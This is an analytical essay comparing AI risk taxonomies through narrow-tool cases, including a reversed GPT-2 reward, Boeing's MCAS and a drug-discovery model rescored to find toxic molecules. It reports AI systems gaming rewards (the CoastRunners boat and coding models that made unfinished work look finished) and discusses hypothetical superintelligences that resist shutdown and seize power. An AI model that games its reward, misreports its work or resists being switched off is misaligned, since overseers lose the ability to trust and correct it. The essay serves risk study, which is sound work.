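$$s(x) = v(x) + e(x)$$

The top of the list will favour options with high values, but also options with large errors in their favour. If v and e are independent, both follow a bell curve around zero, and their variances are σ_v² and σ_e², then the value to expect from an option with score s is:

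$$E[v \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

When the errors vary as much as the true values, the fraction is one half, so an option that scores 30 points above average is expected to be only 15 points better than average. The top-scoring option is still the best bet under these assumptions, but a wider search finds higher scores, and the expected gap between score and true value grows as scores rise.

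A proxy can also be poor before anyone puts pressure on it, as the water company's repair records were.

Only one of the paper's three main AI examples of proxy gaming is an agent. In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players can also score points by hitting targets along the course. The system found a spot where it could hit three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The other two examples are a health-care program that used patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were, and social media software that picks posts to keep people on the platform. These two systems only rank patients or posts by score.

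These two do not seem to be rogue AIs under the definition, because neither chooses what to do next in pursuit of a goal. The definition would cover them only if a "goal" were whatever function the software maximizes, and it would then also cover a spreadsheet that sorts by a badly chosen column.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses *specification gaming*, a term closely related to proxy gaming, only for AI agents that optimize for faulty feedback because someone specified their objectives badly. Slattery and colleagues discuss proxy gaming in a domain of their repository called "AI system safety, failures & limitations". That name fits a badly scored list better than "rogue AIs" does, although their discussion starts from the prospect of AI that rivals or surpasses human intelligence.

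Hendrycks and colleagues use tools as examples because, as they say at the outset, they aim to describe how small-scale cases of each risk might escalate. The tools show how hard it is to write down what people want, and the boat shows that a learning system can find a loophole its makers missed. In the worst case they imagine, a very powerful agent pursues a flawed objective to an extreme without regard for human life. Their argument for how the boat's behavior could escalate to that extreme depends on their expectation that more intelligent systems will be better at gaming proxies. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an intermediate case in which some coding models learned to make unfinished work look finished. Their training had rewarded them largely for passing tests and for scoring well with another model that imitates human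 judgements.

The rogue AI category, however, is a poor guide to preventing harms from narrow tools. An off-switch or research on honesty will not fix a score that measures the wrong thing. Somebody has to compare the proxy with what it stands for and replace it if the two diverge. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend outside testers and auditors, who might notice such a problem, but list them under organizational risks.

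### Boeing's flight software

The paper's account of the Boeing 737 Max crashes raises a similar question about the border between AI race and organizational risks. Boeing was competing with Airbus and wanted to get a more fuel-efficient aircraft to market as quickly as possible. To make the new model more stable, Boeing gave it the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On two flights months apart, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS kept forcing the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues blame inadequate testing and pilot training, and trace both to the rivalry with Airbus.

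MCAS was not an agent, and because it followed a fixed rule and ranked nothing, it wasn't strictly a narrow optimizer either. Hendrycks and colleagues don't call it AI. They use it and the Ford Pinto, a hastily developed car whose petrol tank could explode in a rear collision, as warnings of what competition could do to AI companies.

The paper's explanation justifies putting the crashes under the corporate AI race. But poor testing and training are organizational failures too, and so is MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. The paper's design principles for organizations include redundancy, which means that no single failed component should be able to cause a catastrophe. The paper uses Challenger and Chernobyl to show what can go wrong when competitive pressure is low, which suggests classifying accidents by how much of that pressure the organization faced. Boeing faced a lot, so the crashes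 would fall under the AI race. Oddly, the same skipped test would then be a different kind of risk at Boeing than at a monopoly.

The categories overlap because competition is rarely the closest cause of harm. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless call all four causes "proximate", meaning closest to the event. Boeing's rivalry with Airbus caused harm through decisions that people at Boeing made about design, testing and training. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the same combination in the Uber crash, which was an accident with structural causes.

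Both placements are useful because they call for action from different people. If the problem is a race, regulators should hold every manufacturer to the same standard so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. If the problem is organizational, Boeing should test more thoroughly, train pilots better and stop relying on one sensor. The other two categories, malicious use and rogue AIs, don't apply, since nobody wanted the crashes and MCAS had no goals.

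### A reversed reward at OpenAI

The paper's main AI example of an organizational accident is a programming error. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People looked at four continuations and picked the best one, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices as a score r. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to maximize:

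$$r - \beta \cdot KL$$

KL measures how far the model has moved from the original GPT-2, and β sets how much this matters. Without such a penalty, the model can reach high scores with strings of cheerful nonsense. If ρ(y) is the probability that the original model gives to a continuation y, the best possible result of this training is a model that writes y with a probability proportional to:

$$\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

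Suppose β is 1 and two continuations are equally natural, but one scores 2 and the other −2. The ideal model would write the higher-scoring one about 55 times as often.

Then a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. In effect, it now maximized −r − β·KL, and the factor of 55 favoured the worse continuation.

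The researchers had told raters to score sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Explicit text therefore had the lowest scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any rater halt the training.

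Hendrycks and colleagues describe the output as "hate-filled" as well as sexually explicit, whereas the original paper and OpenAI's blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), mention only sexually explicit text. This difference doesn't affect the classification. The case fits well under organizational risks because it was an accident caused by a bug, and the best remedy was a better procedure. If someone had reversed the sign on purpose to cause harm, it would have belonged under malicious use, where the paper describes researchers altering a drug-discovery program to seek out toxic molecules.

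The case for classifying the GPT-2 failure under rogue AIs is stronger than it looks, because the model was maximizing the opposite of what its makers wanted. That fits "goals against our interests" more literally than the health-care program does. Hendrycks and colleagues presumably call the failure accidental because the model's objective resulted from a human error. But so did the health-care program's objective, since somebody chose costs as the proxy. Both could be classified in Yampolskiy's matrix as human mistakes made before deployment.

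A bad proxy may be harder to find than a reversed sign, because it can look sensible even to a careful reviewer, whereas a reversed sign is obviously a bug once somebody sees it. This difference has nothing to do with whether the software has goals.

OpenAI's project also produced a case of proxy gaming. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles, and told the raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 84 percent of comparisons, although the researchers themselves thought the human-written ones captured the message better. Copied sentences are easy to check, and the researchers suspect that raters chose them to work quickly. Within this one project, the same kind of model therefore provided examples of both an organizational accident, caused by a coding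 error, and a rogue-AI mechanism, caused by flawed ratings.

### Main sources and the links between them

These overlaps would be a serious fault if the categories were meant to be separate, as they are in Critch and Russell's tree. Hendrycks and colleagues promise only an overview of the "main sources" of catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety claimed more in its *AI Safety Newsletter 11*, calling the paper a "clear and comprehensive answer" to the question of why AI is such a risk.

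The paper also describes how the sources interact. In one example, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. The example combines an AI race, organizational risks and malicious use, three of the four sources. The Boeing crashes are likewise easier to understand as the result of a race that led to organizational failures than as a case that belongs in only one of those categories.

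Hendrycks and colleagues also take smaller harms seriously, arguing that people who ignore ongoing harms come to see them as normal and may drift into greater danger. In an appendix of frequently asked questions, they say that an AI needs only a few specific capabilities to cause a catastrophe and might still be unable to iron a shirt. It also doesn't need to seek power, because reckless use, proxy gaming or people's willingness to hand over control could be enough. Their reasoning therefore allows for catastrophes caused by narrow tools.

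The four categories don't cover every harm. The pipe program involves no malice or rivalry, and it has no goals of its own. Organizational risks comes closest, but the introduction defines these as accidents arising from the complexity of AIs and of the organizations developing them. The pipe program only adds two numbers, and it worked as intended. Still, the category suggests a sensible remedy, since an internal audit might have found the unreported leaks.

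The landlords who use a rent-prediction score to reject applicants are harder to classify. They chose to turn people away, so the harm isn't accidental, but they want reliable rent and don't intend to hurt anyone. The AI race category might cover landlords who feel they must screen applicants because their competitors do, but not a national housing charity that uses the score in the same way and has no competitors.

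### Later versions of the scheme

Hendrycks's (2024) textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, opens with a chapter that has the same title and four categories as the paper, and a section on the connections between them. In the online summary of that chapter, Hendrycks describes rogue AIs as "AI systems that may outperform humans in many tasks", whereas Hendrycks had earlier described them as agents far more intelligent than humans. The newer description is broader, but it still wouldn't naturally include a program that outperforms people at ranking pipes and can do nothing else.

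The website for *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* instead lists malicious use, accidents and rogue AI as sources of risk, together with "the role of" racing dynamics and organizational risks. If this wording is deliberate, competition and weak organizations help cause the other risks rather than being separate sources of the same kind. The Boeing crashes would then be accidents to which both contributed. But the phrasing may just be loose, since the publisher's abstract again gives competition equal standing with malicious use and accidents. The abstract also describes the rogue-AI problem as loss of control over "autonomous systems", which again suggests agents.

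The Center for AI Safety also publishes a short version of the paper, which says that catastrophic accidents are a particular risk when organizations put profits before safety. This further blurs the line between the organizational risks and AI race categories, because the original used Challenger and Chernobyl to show that accidents can happen without commercial pressure.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It is about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Misalignment means an AI system takes actions it knows its developer didn't intend, while a mistake means it causes harm without realizing it. A program that scores patients or pipes doesn't know what its developer intended, so its failures can be mistakes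 but not misalignment. For mistakes, the paper recommends ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment.

The DeepMind paper also has a stricter test, under which a harm is structural only if nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The Boeing crashes would fail this test despite the rivalry with Airbus, because a second sensor and a limit on how often MCAS could push the nose down might have prevented them.

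## Decisive and accumulative paths to catastrophe

The third scheme classifies risks by how a catastrophe unfolds. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two paths. One begins with a superintelligent machine, and the other begins with many ordinary AI systems, which can include narrow tools. The paper covers only existential risks, which are risks of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover.

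### The two hypotheses

According to the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) lies in "abrupt large-scale events" that wipe out humanity or permanently reduce what it can achieve. Kasirzadeh considers this the conventional view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks of an existential catastrophe as one decisive event rather than several events that add up to something terrible.

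The usual example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, and then use their bodies as raw material. The example rests on two theses, neither of which applies to the pipe program. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals call for similar intermediate goals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on.

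Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

A toy calculation helps here, though it is much simpler than what Kasirzadeh has in mind. Let R₀ be the largest shock that a society can survive today, d the resilience it loses each year because of AI, and r the resilience it regains through repairs and reforms. After t years, the largest survivable shock is:

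$$R_t = R_0 - (d - r)\,t$$

Suppose R₀ is 100, d is 5 and r is 3. Society could survive a shock of 60 today, but not in 25 years, when R will have fallen to 50. If r were 5, society could survive the same shock at any time. Kasirzadeh expects disruptions to reinforce one another, which would make d grow as the damage mounts, but the outcome would still depend heavily on r.

### How a small fault becomes a collapse

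The paper's method comes from systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another and together produce results that none would produce alone. Kasirzadeh focuses on three parts of the global system (the economy, politics and the military) and traces a catastrophe through four steps.

The accumulative path starts with a perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads, as when a small trading error sets off automated responses across a market, or the failure of one power station affects the rest of a grid. Next, the effects compound. One AI system may build on another's mistaken output and enlarge the error, or a feedback loop may strengthen the disturbance with each cycle. Finally, the system may cross a critical threshold and change abruptly.

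The pipe program could start a small, local version of this process, and no step would require an AI system that plans. The perturbation is a missing repair record, which keeps an old pipe off the list. Its street floods, and insurers raise premiums there. Residents who can afford to move away do. Fewer people are left to report leaks, so the pipe's score stays low while its condition gets worse. Eventually the pipe bursts and the whole district loses water.

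Both hypotheses involve the same four steps, but Kasirzadeh finds three differences between them, two of which are where the trouble starts and how it spreads. The decisive path begins with a single superintelligence, while the accumulative path begins with several kinds of AI, each causing local trouble. A superintelligence could reach almost every part of a connected world, whereas trouble from ordinary systems starts in particular clusters and spreads along certain routes.

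The two paths also differ in how the catastrophe unfolds. On the decisive path, it accelerates without reversing, because each computer the system acquires helps the system acquire more and makes it harder for anyone to intervene. This acceleration requires an agent. On the accumulative path, society may partly recover at times, but the interacting disruptions gradually reduce its ability to correct itself.

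### The perfect storm MISTER

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. AI assistants, AI agents and internet-connected appliances are everywhere in the scenario, but narrow tools alone could cause some of the damage.

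| Part of the scenario | What happens by 2040 | Could narrow tools do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalized propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Partly. A program can rank posts, but an assistant that adapts its arguments to a person is more than a narrow tool |
| Digital insecurity | Criminals break into smart appliances, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids | Mostly not, because the networks have "agentic abilities" |
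| Biological insecurity | Small private labs use AI to develop deadlier pathogens | Yes for the search, though people have to make and release the pathogen |
| Epistemic insecurity | People can't tell synthetic documents and messages from real ones | Only loosely, like the generator in the hate-speech story, though the software needn't be an agent |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves | Largely. A program that ranks faces by their similarity to a photograph would be enough for some of it |
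| Economic destabilization | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and automated trading amplifies market swings | Only some of the trading. The AI systems that took the jobs also maintain and improve themselves |
| Rights infringement | Authorities single people out through discriminatory profiling | Yes, with a score for each person |

On biological threats, Kasirzadeh cites a real experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules.

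The collapse begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and errors in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications become much more serious. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

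The attack probably requires agents, but the hypothesis requires only a triggering event. A severe solar storm could also black out several continents, and it would hit the same weakened society. The role of narrow tools therefore depends on how much they could weaken society beforehand. Without agents, the scenario would still include mass surveillance, unfair profiling, volatile markets and feeds full of propaganda, but it would lose most of the unemployment and the most persuasive manipulation. It is much less clear that the remaining harms could make a blackout permanently fatal to civilization.

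### Would the collapse be permanent, and could anyone see it coming?

One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that a breakdown of society is not an existential catastrophe, because past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide, and the collapse in the MISTER scenario spreads in a similar way.

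This is a good argument that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. The pandemic reached nearly every country, and nearly every country's economy started growing again afterwards. A worse collapse would be harder to reverse, since no unaffected region could send help. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that an irrecoverable collapse of civilization is possible but extremely unlikely.

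Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that worsens the risks and leaves out people who notice what is happening, organize and fight back. English textile workers rebelled against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in creative industries have more recently gone on strike for rules on AI. In terms of the toy calculation, Jedlička thinks Kasirzadeh has neglected r.

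That criticism goes slightly too far, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and mentions in a footnote that negative feedback can contain a disturbance for a while. In the scenario, though, the main attempt at repair, a universal basic income, falls short because of political constraints and because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. Organized opposition might raise r, or it might be the shock that triggers the collapse, since Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a major social rupture.

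The other objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that the model's complexity is an advantage, because it makes the model more realistic than the paperclip story and shows what to monitor, including critical thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signs. Computer simulations could then refine the hypothesis.

The accumulative model may be realistic and still be impossible to use, because Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the thresholds to other research and says that building and validating models of the feedback loops remains a major challenge. Until somebody does this, ten years without a catastrophe could mean either that society is coping well or that a single blackout would make it collapse.

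The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), explains why years without a serious accident are so hard to interpret. The article it responds to suggests that such an accident might lead the public to demand a ban on powerful AI. Vredenburgh thinks this could work for decisive risks but doubts it would for some accumulative ones, which the commentary compares to the financial system before 2008. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules until the system reached its tipping point.

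Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests that central banks use to find out how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. This partly rescues Kasirzadeh's reply, because a tester can ask whether a system would survive a particular shock without knowing exactly where its threshold lies. The difficulty is deciding what to measure. An examiner can count a bank's capital and cash, but no one has an equally good measure of trust in the news or the courts. Vredenburgh agrees that such methods need more work.

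### Source and tempo

Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses each combine a source of catastrophe with a pace. The source is either one superintelligent system or many ordinary ones, and the pace is either abrupt or gradual. These variables give four combinations, but the hypotheses cover only two.

| | Abrupt | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **One superintelligent system** | Decisive path, as with the paperclip maximizer | No name. A government might rely a little more each year on one advanced system until nobody could overrule it |
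| **Ordinary systems, including narrow tools** | No name. A narrow tool might find a deadly pathogen that somebody then releases | Accumulative path, as in the MISTER scenario |

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that there may be other causal pathways, so the empty cells don't contradict the paper. But they matter to anyone using the distinction as a taxonomy. For example, a sudden pandemic that began with a narrow search program would involve neither a superintelligence nor years of accumulated damage.

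One of the paper's footnotes extends the core argument to narrower systems with "extreme, uncontrollable capabilities in specific domains", but this doesn't fill the gap. Although a program that searches for pathogens might have extreme capabilities, its owner can switch it off, and a person has to make and release whatever it finds. The program is therefore dangerous, but not uncontrollable in the way a superintelligence would be.

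The mechanism of the decisive path is a bigger obstacle to including narrow tools. Disaster on this path comes from a system that steadily gains power by gathering resources and resisting interference. A narrow optimizer does neither, even if it is far better than any human at its one task. Kasirzadeh cites Joe Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI for the idea that narrow systems could pose an existential risk, but that work fits a specialized agent better than a program that ranks molecules. Under the footnote, then, the system doesn't have to be general, but it still seems to have to be an agent.

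Other writers have stretched the word "decisive" to cover more cases. Grey and Segerie apply it to any rapid collapse that spreads through connected systems, even without superintelligence. Their small-scale example is the flash crash of 2010. Vredenburgh's version depends on who is in control rather than on speed. Vredenburgh says agents with centralized control over the means of destruction cause decisive risks, such as nuclear war, and uses financial crises, which no single bank controls, as the standard example of accumulative risk. A sudden market collapse could therefore be decisive under Grey and Segerie's definition but accumulative under Vredenburgh's.

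Speed also doesn't clearly separate the two paths. The MISTER catastrophe takes many years to prepare, but it arrives as a sudden attack on the power grid. Grey and Segerie say that the weakness behind a decisive failure also builds up beforehand. Whether a collapse counts as abrupt may therefore depend on when the observer starts measuring.

Vredenburgh adds that the risk of even an abrupt catastrophe can grow gradually, through many decisions to build slightly more advanced AI. If each of n decisions independently carries a probability p of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is:

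$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A single decision with a one in 10,000 risk looks safe, but 1,000 such decisions carry a combined risk of about 9.5 percent. Vredenburgh uses this kind of case against the precautionary principle, under which, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. The principle might require caution about the whole series yet allow each decision in it, and it doesn't specify whether a regulator should assess the series or the individual decisions.

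### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument that belongs in the gradual column but fits neither of its cells very well. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. On its account, these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

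In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that money would stop flowing mainly to workers, who would then have less to spend and less influence over what companies produce. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that are funded by oil revenue and depend little on their citizens.

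Problems in one institution would also spread to the others. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If the state tried to help citizens by distributing AI profits to them, citizens would depend more on the state just as the state came to depend less on them.

This differs from Kasirzadeh's accumulative path because it needs no triggering event and might not look like a collapse. In the milder version, the economy grows quickly and people remain comfortable while their share of influence shrinks. In the more extreme one, they can no longer afford necessities such as food and land because AI systems outbid them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, sensibly list the two as separate risks, alongside takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its users, and preventive war. One of their reasons for opposing a race to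 build human-level AI is that making AI systems do what their users or designers intend would by itself remove only the takeover risk.

It is harder to say whether gradual disempowerment needs agents. Kulveit and colleagues write that it need not involve "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions following their own incentives could drive it. But their explanation of why AI differs from earlier technology assumes that AI has very broad abilities. Machines that wove cloth, washed clothes or did arithmetic took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex work, whereas AI might do the complex work as well.

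Narrow tools already make some economic decisions, such as which products to recommend. These decisions contribute a little to the process, but the tools are unlikely to complete it. Software that replaced a company's purchasing department would have to choose suppliers, place orders and deal with late deliveries, which would make it an agent even if it did not seek power.

Jedlička criticizes this argument too, because it depends on AI spreading in much the same way everywhere. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might absorb job losses that would cause a revolt elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't, and they fear that AI-equipped security forces could stop protests before they have any effect.

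### Harms that stay limited

Both of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses are about existential risk, so they cover a harm that stays limited only as a possible contributor to something worse. If faulty pipe lists flooded thousands of streets and the damage ended there, the floods would be a societal-scale harm under Critch and Russell's definition but would fit neither path. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications. Nobody can tell in advance which ones do, because the thresholds are unknown.

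Some writers argue that present harms deserve more attention because of their possible link to catastrophe. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could polarize society and eventually lead to catastrophe. This argument may persuade people who care only about existential risk, but it makes the case for helping displaced workers depend on a chain of events that no one has shown to be likely, even though losing a job is bad enough to justify help by itself.

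Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, instead use the term more broadly, for risks that develop through repeated use of AI, whether or not the harm is existential. One of their examples is an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations, which may reinforce the same bias across many decisions. The water company fits this description well. The broader term covers many more harms, but it no longer separates a threat to civilization from a neglected street, which was the reason for having a category of existential risk.

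Kasirzadeh proposes connecting the different kinds of risk without merging them. She describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where danger can build up unnoticed. She recommends centralized control of advanced AI for decisive risks, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they track threats to the whole banking system.

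The second arrangement suits narrow tools quite well, because a water regulator can count floods without assessing how intelligent the software is. It is less suited to an abrupt catastrophe caused by a narrow tool, because the catastrophe might be over before the regulators had compared their figures. Controls on advanced AI might also miss the tool.

Li and colleagues want safety tests to follow a system's effects over time instead of judging one output at a time, but they would require less evidence for "a bounded tool for an isolated task" than for a chatbot that gives someone personal advice for years. That is reasonable for a tool used once. But the pipe program repeats its single bounded task every month, and each list it produces looks plausible. Only comparing many months of lists with the actual leaks would reveal which streets it keeps leaving out.

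## A drug-discovery model set to look for toxic molecules

In 2020, the organizers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, to discuss how somebody might misuse its software. The company's scientists had never considered the question, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a summary from King's College London, where one of their co-authors works. To prepare, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues changed how their drug-discovery program scored molecules and ran it overnight. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The team published a short account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

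The program is a narrow optimizer that generates molecules, including ones nobody has ever made, and scores them, rather than ranking a fixed list. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Alex MacKerell, a drug-design researcher who had no part in the work, explains that such systems score molecules on criteria like how well they activate or inhibit a particular protein. The company's program normally also penalizes predicted toxicity, but for the demonstration the team rewarded it instead.

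The output included VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with a few salt-sized grains, as well as other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. Urbina found it surreal how much the night's work resembled an ordinary project. The company had already used the same software to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX, since such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease.

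### Between the list and a weapon

Nobody made any of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, so they didn't narrow down the list by computer or test anything in a laboratory. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that they were right to stop there, because once they had demonstrated the threat, they had an obligation not to push it further.

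The toxicity of the new molecules is therefore only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, distinguishes between predicted and confirmed toxicity. The team showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program and how many candidates it will then produce, but not that any particular candidate is toxic. The molecules with the highest scores are also probably less toxic, on average, than predicted, because molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates tend to rank near the top.

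Turning even a correct prediction into a weapon would take much more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists barriers that some experts still consider significant for novices, including getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, points out that past weapons programmes repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. Urbina and colleagues, however, warned that many companies make molecules to order and that few checks would stop one of them from making a new toxic agent.

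Hendrycks and colleagues introduce malicious use with the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The cult used sarin, a nerve agent that chemists had known for more than fifty years, which suggests that attackers don't usually lack ideas for molecules. A group that can't make known poisons would gain little from a list of new ones. The list would be more useful to a government with its own chemists, and the 2022 paper mentions an "adversarial state" as one possible culprit.

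### The search and the aim

Hendrycks and colleagues write that after the change to its score, the system generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents "entirely on its own". This is a fair description of the search, since nobody steered the program during the night and the team hadn't given it the structure of VX. But people chose what it should look for, changed the score, started the run and read the results. Chemists could have done the same kind of search without the program, though more slowly.

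The phrase is misleading because the alarming part of the episode was the decision to look for poisons, which people made, not the software. The program is a tool under the paper's own distinction between tools and agents. "Candidate chemical warfare agents" also slightly overstates the evidence, since the program predicted toxicity, which is only one requirement for a weapon.

A programming error at OpenAI reversed the reward used to train a GPT-2 model, whereas the scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed part of a score on purpose. A program that maximizes a score works equally well either way, and nothing in it indicates whether the change was a mistake, a warning or a step toward a crime.

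Separating the search from the aim also clarifies what a safeguard has to do. Urbina and colleagues recommended that developers offer public access to their models through an interface and release the code and data only on request. Users of the interface can ask for molecules but can't change how the model scores them, so the developer keeps control of the aim. Ekins suggested that an interface could also limit how many molecules each user gets and return only those with low predicted toxicity. The team's other proposals concern the people who choose the aim, and include checking users' credentials, a hotline for reporting suspicious work and ethics training for science students.

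Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such rules could be premature until somebody shows that the technology readily leads to weapons. That would be hard to do, because anyone who tried might break national law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this legal risk as one reason for the lack of good evidence.

### A hazard without an attacker

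The 2022 experiment had no attacker and hurt nobody, which makes it harder to classify than an actual attack. An attack would be malicious use in the four-source scheme, and criminal or state weaponization in the accountability taxonomy, at least if the attackers had built the tool themselves.

The four-source scheme handles this fairly well, because a source of risk can exist before it does any harm. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the experiment under malicious use, which they define as people intentionally using AI to cause harm. That definition covers the attack Urbina's team was warning about, but not the experiment. Their section on organizational risks fits the experiment better. It covers "gain-of-function" research, in which researchers deliberately make an AI system dangerous to learn what it could do. They say such research may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight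 and responsible sharing of information. Urbina's team took precautions of this kind when it stopped early and withheld operational details, though no outside body seems to have required them.

A developer who releases a design tool in good faith is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case under malicious use too, but they attribute it to recklessness. If a hundred teams could release a dangerous tool and 99 hold back, the most optimistic team can still expose everyone to the risk by releasing it. The case could also be classified as an AI race. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, say that commercial and academic incentives push developers of biological AI models to publish as soon as possible, which leaves little capacity for safeguards.

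In one of the four-source paper's fictional stories, a biotechnology company shares its model with approved researchers, the whole model leaks within weeks, and extremists who have failed for years to engineer a virus succeed with its help. The model also writes instructions for producing the virus, so it is more than a narrow tool. The leak is an organizational failure, and the attack is malicious use. Better security at the company or better control of the materials the extremists needed could have prevented the deaths.

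The accountability taxonomy cannot classify the experiment itself, because its decision tree starts with a harm that has happened or that somebody imagines. For an imagined attack, the classification depends on who counts as the creator. If terrorists changed the scoring in a firm's drug-discovery program, and the firm counts as the creator, the attack would be Type 2, "bigger than expected", because the firm would not have expected such an impact. *TASRA*'s description of Type 2 includes the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype". But Critch and Russell put the therapy algorithm under criminal weaponization when somebody alters its goal to cause trauma, and altering a drug program's goal to find poisons is the same kind of change. The first label suggests that the firm should have thought harder about misuse, while the second suggests making the software harder to modify.

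The type also depends on what the creator expected, and the 2022 paper may have changed what developers expect. Before it appeared, a developer who released a molecule generator could honestly say they had never considered misuse. A developer who has read it may well expect a substantial risk. If criminals then misuse the tool, and the developer still counts as its creator, the harm becomes Type 4, willful indifference. That label is fair to a company that ignores the warning to save money, but not to an academic group that weighs the danger, adds the safeguards it can and publishes because it thinks the medical benefits are greater. A group that never considered misuse would get the milder label of Type 2 or Type 3, even though it took less care.

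### Why an attack could be abrupt

Kasirzadeh cites the 2022 experiment as a wake-up call in the MISTER scenario, which illustrates the accumulative path. But an attack could be sudden. The computer search takes hours, and although the preparations might take years, the public would see nothing until somebody released the chemical.

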